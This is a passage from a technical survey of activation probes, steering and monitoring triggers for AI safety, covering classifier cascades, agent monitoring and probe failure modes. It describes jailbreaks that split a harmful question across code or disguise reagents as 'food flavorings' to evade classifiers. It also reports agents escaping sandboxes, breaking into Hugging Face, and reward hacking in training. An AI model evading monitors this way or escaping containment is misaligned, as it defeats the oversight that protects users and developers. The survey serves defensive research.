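|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.36 |
| Static clamping | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The static method chose its features differently, so this table doesn't isolate the effect of counting. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also clamped their own features without the count. Strong clamps then removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, which had stayed above 99% with the count.

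A harder test was to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it knew from a fan wiki about them. The guardrails reduced its score on questions about the novels by 94.7%, while its score on the wiki material rose slightly. They reduced word-for-word recall by only 44.7%.

### The dominance theorem

Muhamed and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the dynamic method disturbs fewer harmless inputs than static clamping without missing any more harmful ones. The proof compares which inputs each method changes. Static clamping changes every input with ρ > 0, because a single active token is enough. The dynamic method changes only those with ρ > τ, so the two differ on inputs where 0 < ρ ≤ τ.

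The theorem requires that some harmless inputs, but no harmful ones, fall in this band. The dynamic method can then leave the band alone without missing any harmful inputs, and it disturbs fewer harmless ones. For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 harmless inputs contain at least one active token, but only 50 exceed τ. Static clamping disturbs all 300, while the dynamic method disturbs only 50. If every harmful input exceeds τ, both methods catch the same number. But if 4% of harmful inputs fall in the band, the dynamic method misses them and the theorem no longer applies.

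The proof is correct, but its result depends heavily on the condition, which real inputs will often break because ρ is an average. A dangerous 50-token question at the end of a harmless 5,000-token document can raise ρ by at most about one percentage point.

The theorem is also only about how many inputs a method changes, not how much it changes them. Static clamping edits a feature only at the tokens where it is active, while the dynamic method edits all the selected features at every token. Each false alarm from the dynamic method can therefore do more damage, even if there are fewer false alarms. The MMLU results suggest that this tradeoff is worthwhile on short exam questions, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

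A second theorem states that, for a given false-alarm rate, no rule catches more harmful inputs than a threshold on ρ. It assumes that the relative likelihood of harmful and harmless text depends only on ρ and never falls as ρ rises, so for a given ρ, it makes no difference which features were active or where. This assumption is doubtful, since a feature for a particular toxin is surely stronger evidence of harm than one for biology in general.

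### Whether prompting works better

Instead of using any of these methods, a developer could simply tell the model what to do. Wu and colleagues tested this simpler alternative in the steering half of AXBENCH, where each method had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

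| Method | Average steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, picked by its label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, picked with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples had greatly improved detection, but it did not improve steering.

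Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that the SAE results were too pessimistic because the features had poor labels. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching their activity to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the features that matched best and had a measurable effect on the model's output. Clamping these features scored close to the LoRA result in AXBENCH for several of the Stack Exchange forums.

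The reply shows that labels were a large part of the problem, but its subtitle's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines needs qualifying. The LoRA score came from the original AXBENCH concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own, simpler concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler concepts, and they acknowledge that SAE steering was still not fully competitive with it. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

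Both studies steered every token of every response, so neither tested conditional steering. Two of the conditional studies compared it with prompting. Lee and colleagues told models to answer only one category of question and refuse the rest, and CAST restricted them better in most categories. Goyal and colleagues put a short instruction to avoid toxic content before each prompt. At high strengths, conditional steering on Gemma left less toxicity than this instruction did. But these were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so prompting had little chance of working.

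The objection from AXBENCH still applies when steering is conditional, because a condition spares the responses that don't need steering but doesn't improve the quality of those that do. The objection is strongest when a steered response still has to be useful, for example when steering should change its tone or bring in a subject. It is weaker for refusals, which only need to decline clearly, and CAST achieved this on most harmful prompts.

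Prompting can also be conditional. A trigger could insert an instruction when it fires, much as UPAIR inserts a request to review the reasoning. The fairest test would compare an inserted instruction with an activation edit using the same trigger and prompts, so that both are subject to the same false alarms. None of these four studies ran that test.

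## Stopping or escalating: internal triggers in deployed systems

Apart from Goodfire's discontinued interface, the internal triggers that companies have described for real traffic call a larger model, stop the response or alert a person when a probe's score is high. They don't edit activations or adjust logits.

Companies have explained only part of this choice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a reason for escalating to a larger model. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first check that only triggers a second, because the first check doesn't refuse anyone by itself. Companies have said less about why their systems don't edit. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, list feeding classifier signals directly into sampling as future work, so Anthropic evidently sees some promise in it. They don't explain why the current system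 doesn't do this.

The other likely reasons are inferences from how the actions behave. An unnecessary escalation uses a little computation, while an unnecessary edit changes the user's answer. A stop needs no tuning beyond its threshold, whereas SafeSwitch needed a trained refusal head and CAST needed hand-picked layers and strengths. Stops are also easier to test, because testers only have to check whether harmful text got through. After an edit, they must also judge whether the answer is still good. An edit also has to happen while the server is computing the next token, which leaves very little time.

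### Anthropic's path to a probe

Anthropic's first system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output as it streamed. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what is allowed. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased the computation required by 23.7%.

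Each classifier saw only one side of the exchange, which attackers exploited. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Disguises like these also tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

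Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the exchange classifier, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. Google DeepMind's design for Gemini also puts a probe before a larger model, though *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that this design monitors only inputs.

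### How the probe and the classifier work together

At each token, Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector x_t and computes a score:

z_t = w · x_t + b

During training, the program averages this score over 16 tokens, so a single stray high value counts for little. In use, a running average does much the same and needs only one stored number per response:

z̄_t = (1 − β) z̄_{t−1} + β z_t

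The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph, because its tokens are labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄_t), so a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then give the opening low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring token gets the most weight, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to set off the alarm.

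When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier at blocking these attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

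### Costs, refusals and 1,700 hours of attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
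|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the two-stage system without a probe. The factor of 8 better measures the probe's savings, because the factor of 40 also reflects a newer classifier and other software improvements. The published figures account for the factor of 8 almost exactly. The small classifier used 77% of the two-stage system's computation, so removing it reduces relative computation from 27.8% to 6.4%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then reduces it to 3.5%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus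 4.

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the live service) on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. This includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals was at most 0.05%. Out of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made refusals 110 times as common.

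Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured from Anthropic's later version of that system, which refused 0.073%. In the table, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system without a probe both refused less than the final system. The figures come from different periods, however, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic.

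Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but not that the probe made it harder to break. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one is unsurprising. Testers in the reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. The probe clearly added a large saving with no visible loss of protection.

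### Monitoring agents and training runs

OpenAI uses a longer chain of checks for its own models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes come first. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

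OpenAI tested the system on the record of an earlier incident, in which agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September 2026, when a model in training got onto the live internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. These times are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. An alert after half an hour is early enough to stop an agent that needs a day to do damage, but too late to stop a chatbot from giving a harmful answer, which can take well under a minute.

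In September 2026, Goodfire published probes that detect reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire has proposed a similar use for these probes, pausing a run when they detect reward hacking. In October, it released monitors on Baseten, a platform for running AI models. Press accounts report either 93% detection with 5.5% false alarms or 94% with 8.7%. These figures could come from one monitor at two thresholds or from two different tests. Either false-alarm rate would be tolerable for a first check or a brief pause, but far too high for ending responses automatically.

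A probe is also worth having only if it detects something that a simpler check would miss. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes training a very small Qwen model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole in the scoring. Probes detected the resulting hack almost perfectly, but the hack was to copy a value from the prompt, which a basic text search could also find. The model never learned a subtler hack, so the experiment couldn't test probes where they would be most useful.

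With agents, a good time to intervene is just before a tool call. The agent must write out the whole call before the software runs it. Nothing outside the model changes until then, so the system has time for a slower check and can decline to run the call. *AASE* (2026), a framework from Google, includes Agent Action Gating, which uses activations to defend against prompt injection, where a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. It detected all 262 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark on all seven models tested, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00. On the models with an AUROC below 1, a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also block some harmless actions.

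Such probes also may not detect the coming action at all. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report negative results for three methods on three families of models. They distinguish a signal that predicts a harmful action from one that only describes the prompt or the response so far. The distinction matters for a gate because a probe that detects only the presence of an injected instruction will also stop an agent that was about to ignore it.

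### Capturing activations on a busy server

Reading activations is easy in a research program that runs one prompt at a time, but harder on a production server, which processes many requests together and often splits the model across several processors. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company added activation capture to SGLang, an open-source server program, for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking.

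Goodfire split the model's weights across eight GPUs, so reading one GPU before the server combined their partial results would give only part of the activations. Goodfire therefore captured the residual stream just after the MLP's output was added, when the server had already combined the partial results.

The server also joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, and it may split a long prompt into chunks and process them at different times. The capture program therefore has to track which activations belong to which request. A tracking mistake would have mixed up Goodfire's research data, but in a system that uses triggers it could stop the wrong user's response.

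Moving the activations off the GPU can also delay the model if the transfer blocks its next computation. Goodfire first copied them to a reserved area of the GPU's memory, which is fast, and had a separate process move them out from there. This let it capture activations for 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU machine. The activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. A monitor can avoid nearly all of this transfer and storage by computing the probe's score on the GPU and sending out only the score, which takes about 4 bytes.

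The probe itself adds almost no delay. *AASE* reports 0.002 milliseconds, whereas Llama-3.1-8B took 25 milliseconds per token in the DESCAPE experiments. For a complete check, *AASE* reports 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, compared with 306 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. Google's page for *AASE* lists only one figure, 33 milliseconds. The 19 to 92 milliseconds presumably include running the model on the text, which a service has to do anyway to generate the response.

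### Reusing the draft head

Many servers save time with speculative decoding. A small add-on to the model, the draft head, predicts the next few tokens. The full model then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. To predict well, the draft head processes the whole text and stores its own keys and values.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns the draft head into a classifier. The head normally takes in the model's last-layer activations and the embedding of the next token. The method replaces that embedding with a learned vector, runs the head once more, and applies a linear probe to its output. Training adjusts only the learned vector and the probe, about 8,200 parameters for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Running the head several times in a row, with a different learned vector each time, usually made little difference.

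The draft head can attend to every earlier position, so it can find evidence that a single activation vector no longer contains. One test involved detecting personal information hidden in documents of about 2,000 tokens. A small neural probe on the averaged activations was right 72% of the time. The speculative probe was right on all 100 test documents, as was MultiMax, a probe designed for Gemini that scores every token and keeps the highest scores.

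The next table shows accuracy on four other tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. Half of the examples in each task were positive, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the text without any training for the task.

| Task | Neural probe on the last token | MultiMax | Speculative probe, one run | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system's instructions | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 80.3 |
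| Reasoning repeats itself | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 51.5 |
| Reasoning explores several branches | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 53.0 |
| Prompt is unsafe | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

The two reasoning tests had only 200 examples each, so differences of a point or two mean little. Every method's safety result is modest, and an error rate of over 20% would rule out stopping responses on this signal alone. The speculative probe held up better when Zhang and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model's safety probes on a different collection of prompts. With two runs, it scored 79%, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69%.

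Whether the speculative probe saves computation depends on how often the system checks the text. Zhang and colleagues compare the computation required for a single check of a whole text, where their method uses much less than MultiMax. But MultiMax can keep its highest scores so far and process only the newest token. With 4,096 activations per token, that takes about 410,000 multiplications, while each run of the draft head takes at least 17 million. The speculative probe is therefore a good choice for occasional checks on a long response, such as whether the reasoning has started to loop, but a poor one for checks at every token.

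The speculative probe reads only tokens that the full model has already accepted, and it discards its intermediate results. It therefore doesn't change the text or make the draft head's predictions worse. It can't prevent the latest token, because the server has already generated it.

### Why acting within the same step is harder

A monitor that runs alongside generation can return its verdict after the model has moved on to later tokens. If a verdict takes 300 milliseconds and the model writes a token every 25 milliseconds, the verdict arrives 12 tokens after the text it refers to. The service can hold those tokens back until the verdict arrives, or show them and stop afterwards. To edit the next token, however, the system must compute the signal, compare it with the threshold and apply the edit before the sampler draws the token, and any delay holds up every other request in the batch.

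Servers also gain speed by recording the GPU's operations for a step in advance and replaying them each time. These recordings, called CUDA graphs, make it difficult to run an operation only when a condition is met. Goodfire chose not to support them because it was processing finished text, where they help less. They help most during generation, so this choice would sacrifice more speed for a trigger that acts then.

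For a simple edit, the server can avoid this problem by adding the steering vector for every request at every step, multiplied by a gate that is 0 unless that request's trigger has fired. The recorded operations stay the same while the numbers change. The same approach works for adding to logits. Conditional steering on a fast server is therefore feasible in principle, and Goodfire reports turning Kimi K2's features up and down in real time while the model was reasoning.

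This scheme doesn't suit triggers that must call a second model or, like Ember's `handle_when`, run a developer's own code. Waiting 306 milliseconds for Llama Guard before each 25-millisecond token would make generation about 13 times slower. This favours escalation, where the second model can run while the first continues to write.

Edits can also cancel some of the benefit of speculative decoding, because the draft head guesses tokens before the edit changes the scores. Suppose it drafts four tokens that the unedited model would have accepted, but the edit changes the second. The server has to discard the third and fourth as well, so the pass yields two tokens instead of at least four. A stop avoids this problem because the server ends the request and gives its place in the batch to another.

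## Misfires: false alarms, misses and what they cost

The right fix for a misfire depends on its cause. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other, which helps only if harmful cases already tend to score higher than harmless ones. If the signal measures the wrong thing, the developer needs new training examples or another feature.

### Topic instead of intention

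A request for help with a poisoning and a request to moderate forum posts about poisoning share much of their vocabulary. If the harmful training examples all concern dangerous subjects and the harmless ones concern recipes and holidays, a probe can separate them by subject alone. SafeSwitch's false alarms on Jim Crow and on killing a mosquito fit this pattern. Probes that score text as it arrives are especially prone to it, because they score a request before it is complete, and a technical term is often the earliest sign of harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) investigated the poor performance of such probes on unfamiliar data and confirmed in controlled experiments that they had learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness.

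Experiments first published in July 2026 measured the problem with matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in a similar form. The harmful request asked for something that would help cause harm, while the legitimate one asked for work such as analysis, moderation, prevention or authorized defence. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

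The researchers trained a difference-of-means detector on each of five open models, using broad collections of harmful and harmless requests that were not matched by topic. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the harmful requests in a selection set. The AUROC was at least 0.996 on new requests of the same broad kind, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 matched pairs.

The table compares these detectors with three others from the same work. The last column gives results for XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The ranges cover three to five models.

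| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, broad training data | 94–100% | 69–99% | 0–1.2% |
| Other probes, broad training data | 20–67% | 0–21% | 0% |
| Linear classifier, trained on matched pairs | 95% | 33–51% | 80–98% |
| Gate that reads the first words of the answer | 90–99% | 46–74% | 63–70% |

The third row comes from a different and harder set of 163 pairs, with the threshold chosen to catch 95% of the harmful requests in that set. The researchers also trained a small neural network and a classifier with a curved boundary on the same pairs. Across five models, the three kinds of classifier blocked between 79.6% and 100% of the XSTest prompts. These high rates apply only to detectors trained on the matched pairs. The difference-of-means detectors blocked almost none of the same prompts but failed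 on the matched pairs.

This likely happened because the matched pairs contained no ordinary short questions, so training did not determine how such questions should score. A good result on XSTest is equally weak evidence that a detector will not misfire on text from a toxicologist or a content moderator. A developer needs to test on both kinds of harmless text and on ordinary traffic.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner on the difference-of-means signal in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs. But scores varied between topics, so a harmless request on one topic could outscore a harmful request on another. Even when the researchers chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

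Changing the training data helped more. Classifiers trained on matched examples reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs from the set of 70, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets. However, a classifier that used only the words in the request reached 0.955 on the 70 pairs after similar training, and the activations added no measurable information beyond those words. Some of the improvement may come from recurring patterns in the generated wording.

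The researchers conclude that a detector can rank requests by risk and still not provide a usable boundary between help and refusal. Matched training recovered the distinction, so they don't conclude that activations lack information about context. They also labelled each request as written, so authorization counted only if the request mentioned it. No detector can recover a legitimate purpose that the user never states, so a system that depends on the purpose has to ask the user or check the account.

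### A label that covers part of the feature

A probe is usually named after its training labels, but it may have learned something narrower. Haralambiev (2026) argues that this is true of deception probes, which rely on an internal conflict between a model's true goals and its stated behaviour. That conflict should leave a trace in the residual stream. A misaligned model without it would leave no such trace for the probe to detect.

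Ordinary testing can hide this kind of miss. If all the test examples involve knowing concealment, the probe may catch every one, and the developer may then conclude that the "deception" probe covers all harmful misalignment. Lowering the threshold won't catch cases that lack the trace. It will only add false alarms from anything else that resembles internal conflict, perhaps including a model writing dialogue for a liar.

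The opposite mistake is a label narrower than the feature, as with the "John" neuron, whose output is the same for a password cracker and for a Gospel. This causes false alarms when the feature activates on a meaning the label leaves out. Automatic labels rely on examples of high activation, which can reveal these extra meanings but not the cases the feature should cover and doesn't, since those never activate it. To find misses, the developer has to start from examples of the concept and check whether the feature responds.

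### Feature splitting and absorption

A trigger on an SAE feature can also miss because of feature splitting, in which a concept that one feature covers in a small SAE spreads over several narrower features in a larger one. Goyal and colleagues cite an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), where a feature for words starting with L split into lowercase and uppercase features. A trigger on the lowercase feature would miss every word starting with a capital L, even though the feature's label, "starts with L", might look accurate on a few examples.

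Splitting is a problem for a trigger that monitors only one of the narrower features, although their extra detail can help somebody who wants to understand the model. In the toxicity experiments, single features from the wider SAE steered less effectively because of splitting, and summing them nearly closed the gap. Those experiments measured steering, not detection, so the number of misses a trigger would have is unknown. The corresponding fix would be to monitor the whole group and fire when any feature in it, or their sum, passes a threshold.

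In feature absorption, a broad feature still works on some inputs but stays inactive on others it should cover. Suppose an SAE has a feature for insults and another for the word "idiot". Since "idiot" is normally an insult, both should be active on it. But training penalizes activity, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by building the insult direction into the "idiot" feature and leaving the general feature at zero.

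The saving is easy to calculate. Let g be the direction for insults in general and s the direction for this particular word, both of length 1 and at right angles. The SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

two features: 1 × g + 1 × s, total activity = 2

one feature: √2 × (g + s)/√2, total activity = √2 ≈ 1.41

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The insult feature then responds to most insults but not to "idiot". Its automatic label will probably still be "insults", because the passages that activate it are all insults.

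Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the feature's value is zero, as it is on unrelated text such as a recipe. The misses also recur on the same words, which may be common ones, because frequent words are the most likely to have their own features. Adding the "idiot" feature to the trigger catches that word, but the developer still has to find the other words that the trigger misses.

A linear probe on the original activations avoids the problem, because absorption changes only the SAE's decomposition of the activations. The insult direction g is still present in the residual stream. This may be one reason simple probes did slightly better than single SAE features in AXBENCH, although that benchmark didn't test for absorption.

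### From short inputs to very long ones

A threshold can also fail because the real inputs differ from those used to set it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied an extreme case in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with large amounts of code.

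Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because the many harmless tokens pull the mean down. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without an attack.

An attention probe gives important tokens more weight, but it has the same problem when the input is long enough. Even if each attack token had 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 attack tokens would have under 2% of the total weight in the long input.

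Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution, but a harmless input of 900,000 tokens has 900 times as many chances of a stray high value as one of 1,000 tokens. A threshold that rarely fires on short inputs may therefore fire on a large share of long ones.

Kramár and colleagues designed probes to avoid both failures. Each probe first passes every token's activations through a small neural network. One of the probes, MultiMax, then uses several scoring units, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score over the whole input. This prevents dilution but keeps much of the weakness of a maximum.

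Their preferred design takes averages over short windows before it takes a maximum. For the window of ten tokens ending at position t, a head computes

v̄_t = (Σ a_j v_j) / (Σ a_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

where v_j is the score of token j and a_j is its weight. The result is the highest v̄_t anywhere in the input. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the score, and one stray token has less influence unless its weight is very large.

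A third group of designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced variants of MultiMax.

The table gives error rates in percent. The false alarm rate is for ordinary traffic, while the weighted error also covers other tests, including legitimate security questions, attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks.

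| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
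| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Maximum of window averages | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

The plain mean missed nearly every attack in long inputs. The maximum of a running average missed very few, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 1% on short inputs to nearly 14% on long ones. The window design greatly reduced both problems. Training on long inputs worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

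The window probe also missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper's text, one of the new probes outperforms all the language models tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error than any probe in the main results. The uncertainty is large, so it is fairer to say that the best probes came close to a language model's performance at a tiny fraction of its cost.

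Combining the two gave better results than either alone. The system has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

probe score at or below τ₁: treat the input as harmless

between τ₁ and τ₂: ask Gemini 2.5 Flash

at or above τ₂: treat the input as an attack

With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, this system had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though again with wide uncertainty. It sends an input to Flash only when the probe's score is inconclusive, so a false alarm with a high score goes uncorrected. Anthropic's system instead sends every high-scoring input to a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

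The format of the text can matter as much as its length. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests in look-alike characters, a common disguise in jailbreak tests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. The experiment measured the model's own refusals and involved no internal trigger, but testing a trigger on disguised attacks and counting false alarms only on normal text would miss the same problem.

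### Changes to the model

A trigger's weights and threshold are set for one version of a model. Suppose an update leaves the probe's direction intact but shrinks the activations along it by a fifth. A passage that used to score 10 now scores 8, and a threshold of 9 misses it. The model's answers may look the same as before, so nobody would notice the problem without testing the trigger itself.

Even a change of software can affect how many harmful prompts a gate blocks. In the July 2026 experiments, the gate that reads the first words of the answer blocked 95.8% of harmful prompts with one implementation of Llama 3.1 8B and 89.0% with another. The share of harmless prompts it blocked hardly changed, at 32.3% and 30.2%, so a developer who monitored only the false-alarm rate would not have noticed the drop in harmful prompts blocked.

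Other changes do little harm. Goyal and colleagues used SAEs from the base version of Gemma on its instruction-tuned version, and they still worked for reducing toxicity. Moving a detector to a different model is less reliable. The July researchers aligned the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen without labels, then transferred classifiers between them. AUROCs ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.90. Lee and Kondor's successful transfer from Qwen to Mistral therefore may not carry over to other pairs of models or other tasks.

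Developers can guard against misfires after a model update by keeping a fixed set of labelled texts, running it through every new version of the model and resetting the threshold before the trigger can act. If the trigger's scores also rank the texts less accurately than before, the developer has to retrain the probe. For a trigger that uses an SAE feature, the developer may have to train a new SAE, which takes much more computation.

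### What each mistake costs

How much a misfire matters depends on the intervention it triggers or fails to trigger. A false alarm that slightly changes a logit often leaves the answer unchanged. One that forces a refusal leaves the user without an answer and may reduce their trust, but they can usually rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

Aborting an agent can do much more harm. An agent that is moving a company's customer records to a new database may have copied half of them when the alarm goes off. The computation so far is lost, and a person has to work out which records are where. Aborting does little harm if it happens before the agent first changes the database. Pausing the agent and saving its state is also less harmful than aborting, provided somebody reviews the alarm soon.

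Misses also vary in severity. A missed insult is unpleasant, but a missed request for help with a weapon could be disastrous. A sensible threshold takes into account false alarms, misses and how common the bad cases are.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Suppose that the probability of harm in a given case is p, and that the action always prevents the harm. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) C_F, and not firing has an expected cost of p C_M. The system should therefore fire when

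p C_M > (1 − p) C_F, which is the same as p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the system should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds about 1%. If the system would instead abort an agent's task, and a miss is only twice as bad as a wrong abort, the probability has to exceed 33%.

A probe's raw output is rarely the right value of p, because harmful examples usually make up a much larger share of training sets than of real traffic. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If real traffic has one harmful request for every 1,000 harmless ones, the odds become 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. That is just below the 1% needed for a refusal.

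A developer can avoid probabilities by counting errors at several thresholds and adding up the losses. In a made-up example with 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, a miss counts as a loss of 100 units. A false alarm counts as a loss of 0.1 units if it changes the logits, 1 if it causes a refusal and 50 if it aborts a task.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, logit change | Total cost, refusal | Total cost, abort |
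|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 2,000 | **700** | 2,500 | 100,500 |
| Medium | 20 | 200 | 2,020 | **2,200** | 12,000 |
| High | 50 | 10 | 5,001 | 5,010 | **5,500** |

The same signal needs a different threshold for each action. Without a trigger, the 100 harmful requests would cause a loss of 10,000 units. Aborting tasks at the medium threshold is therefore worse than doing nothing, even though the trigger catches 80% of those requests.

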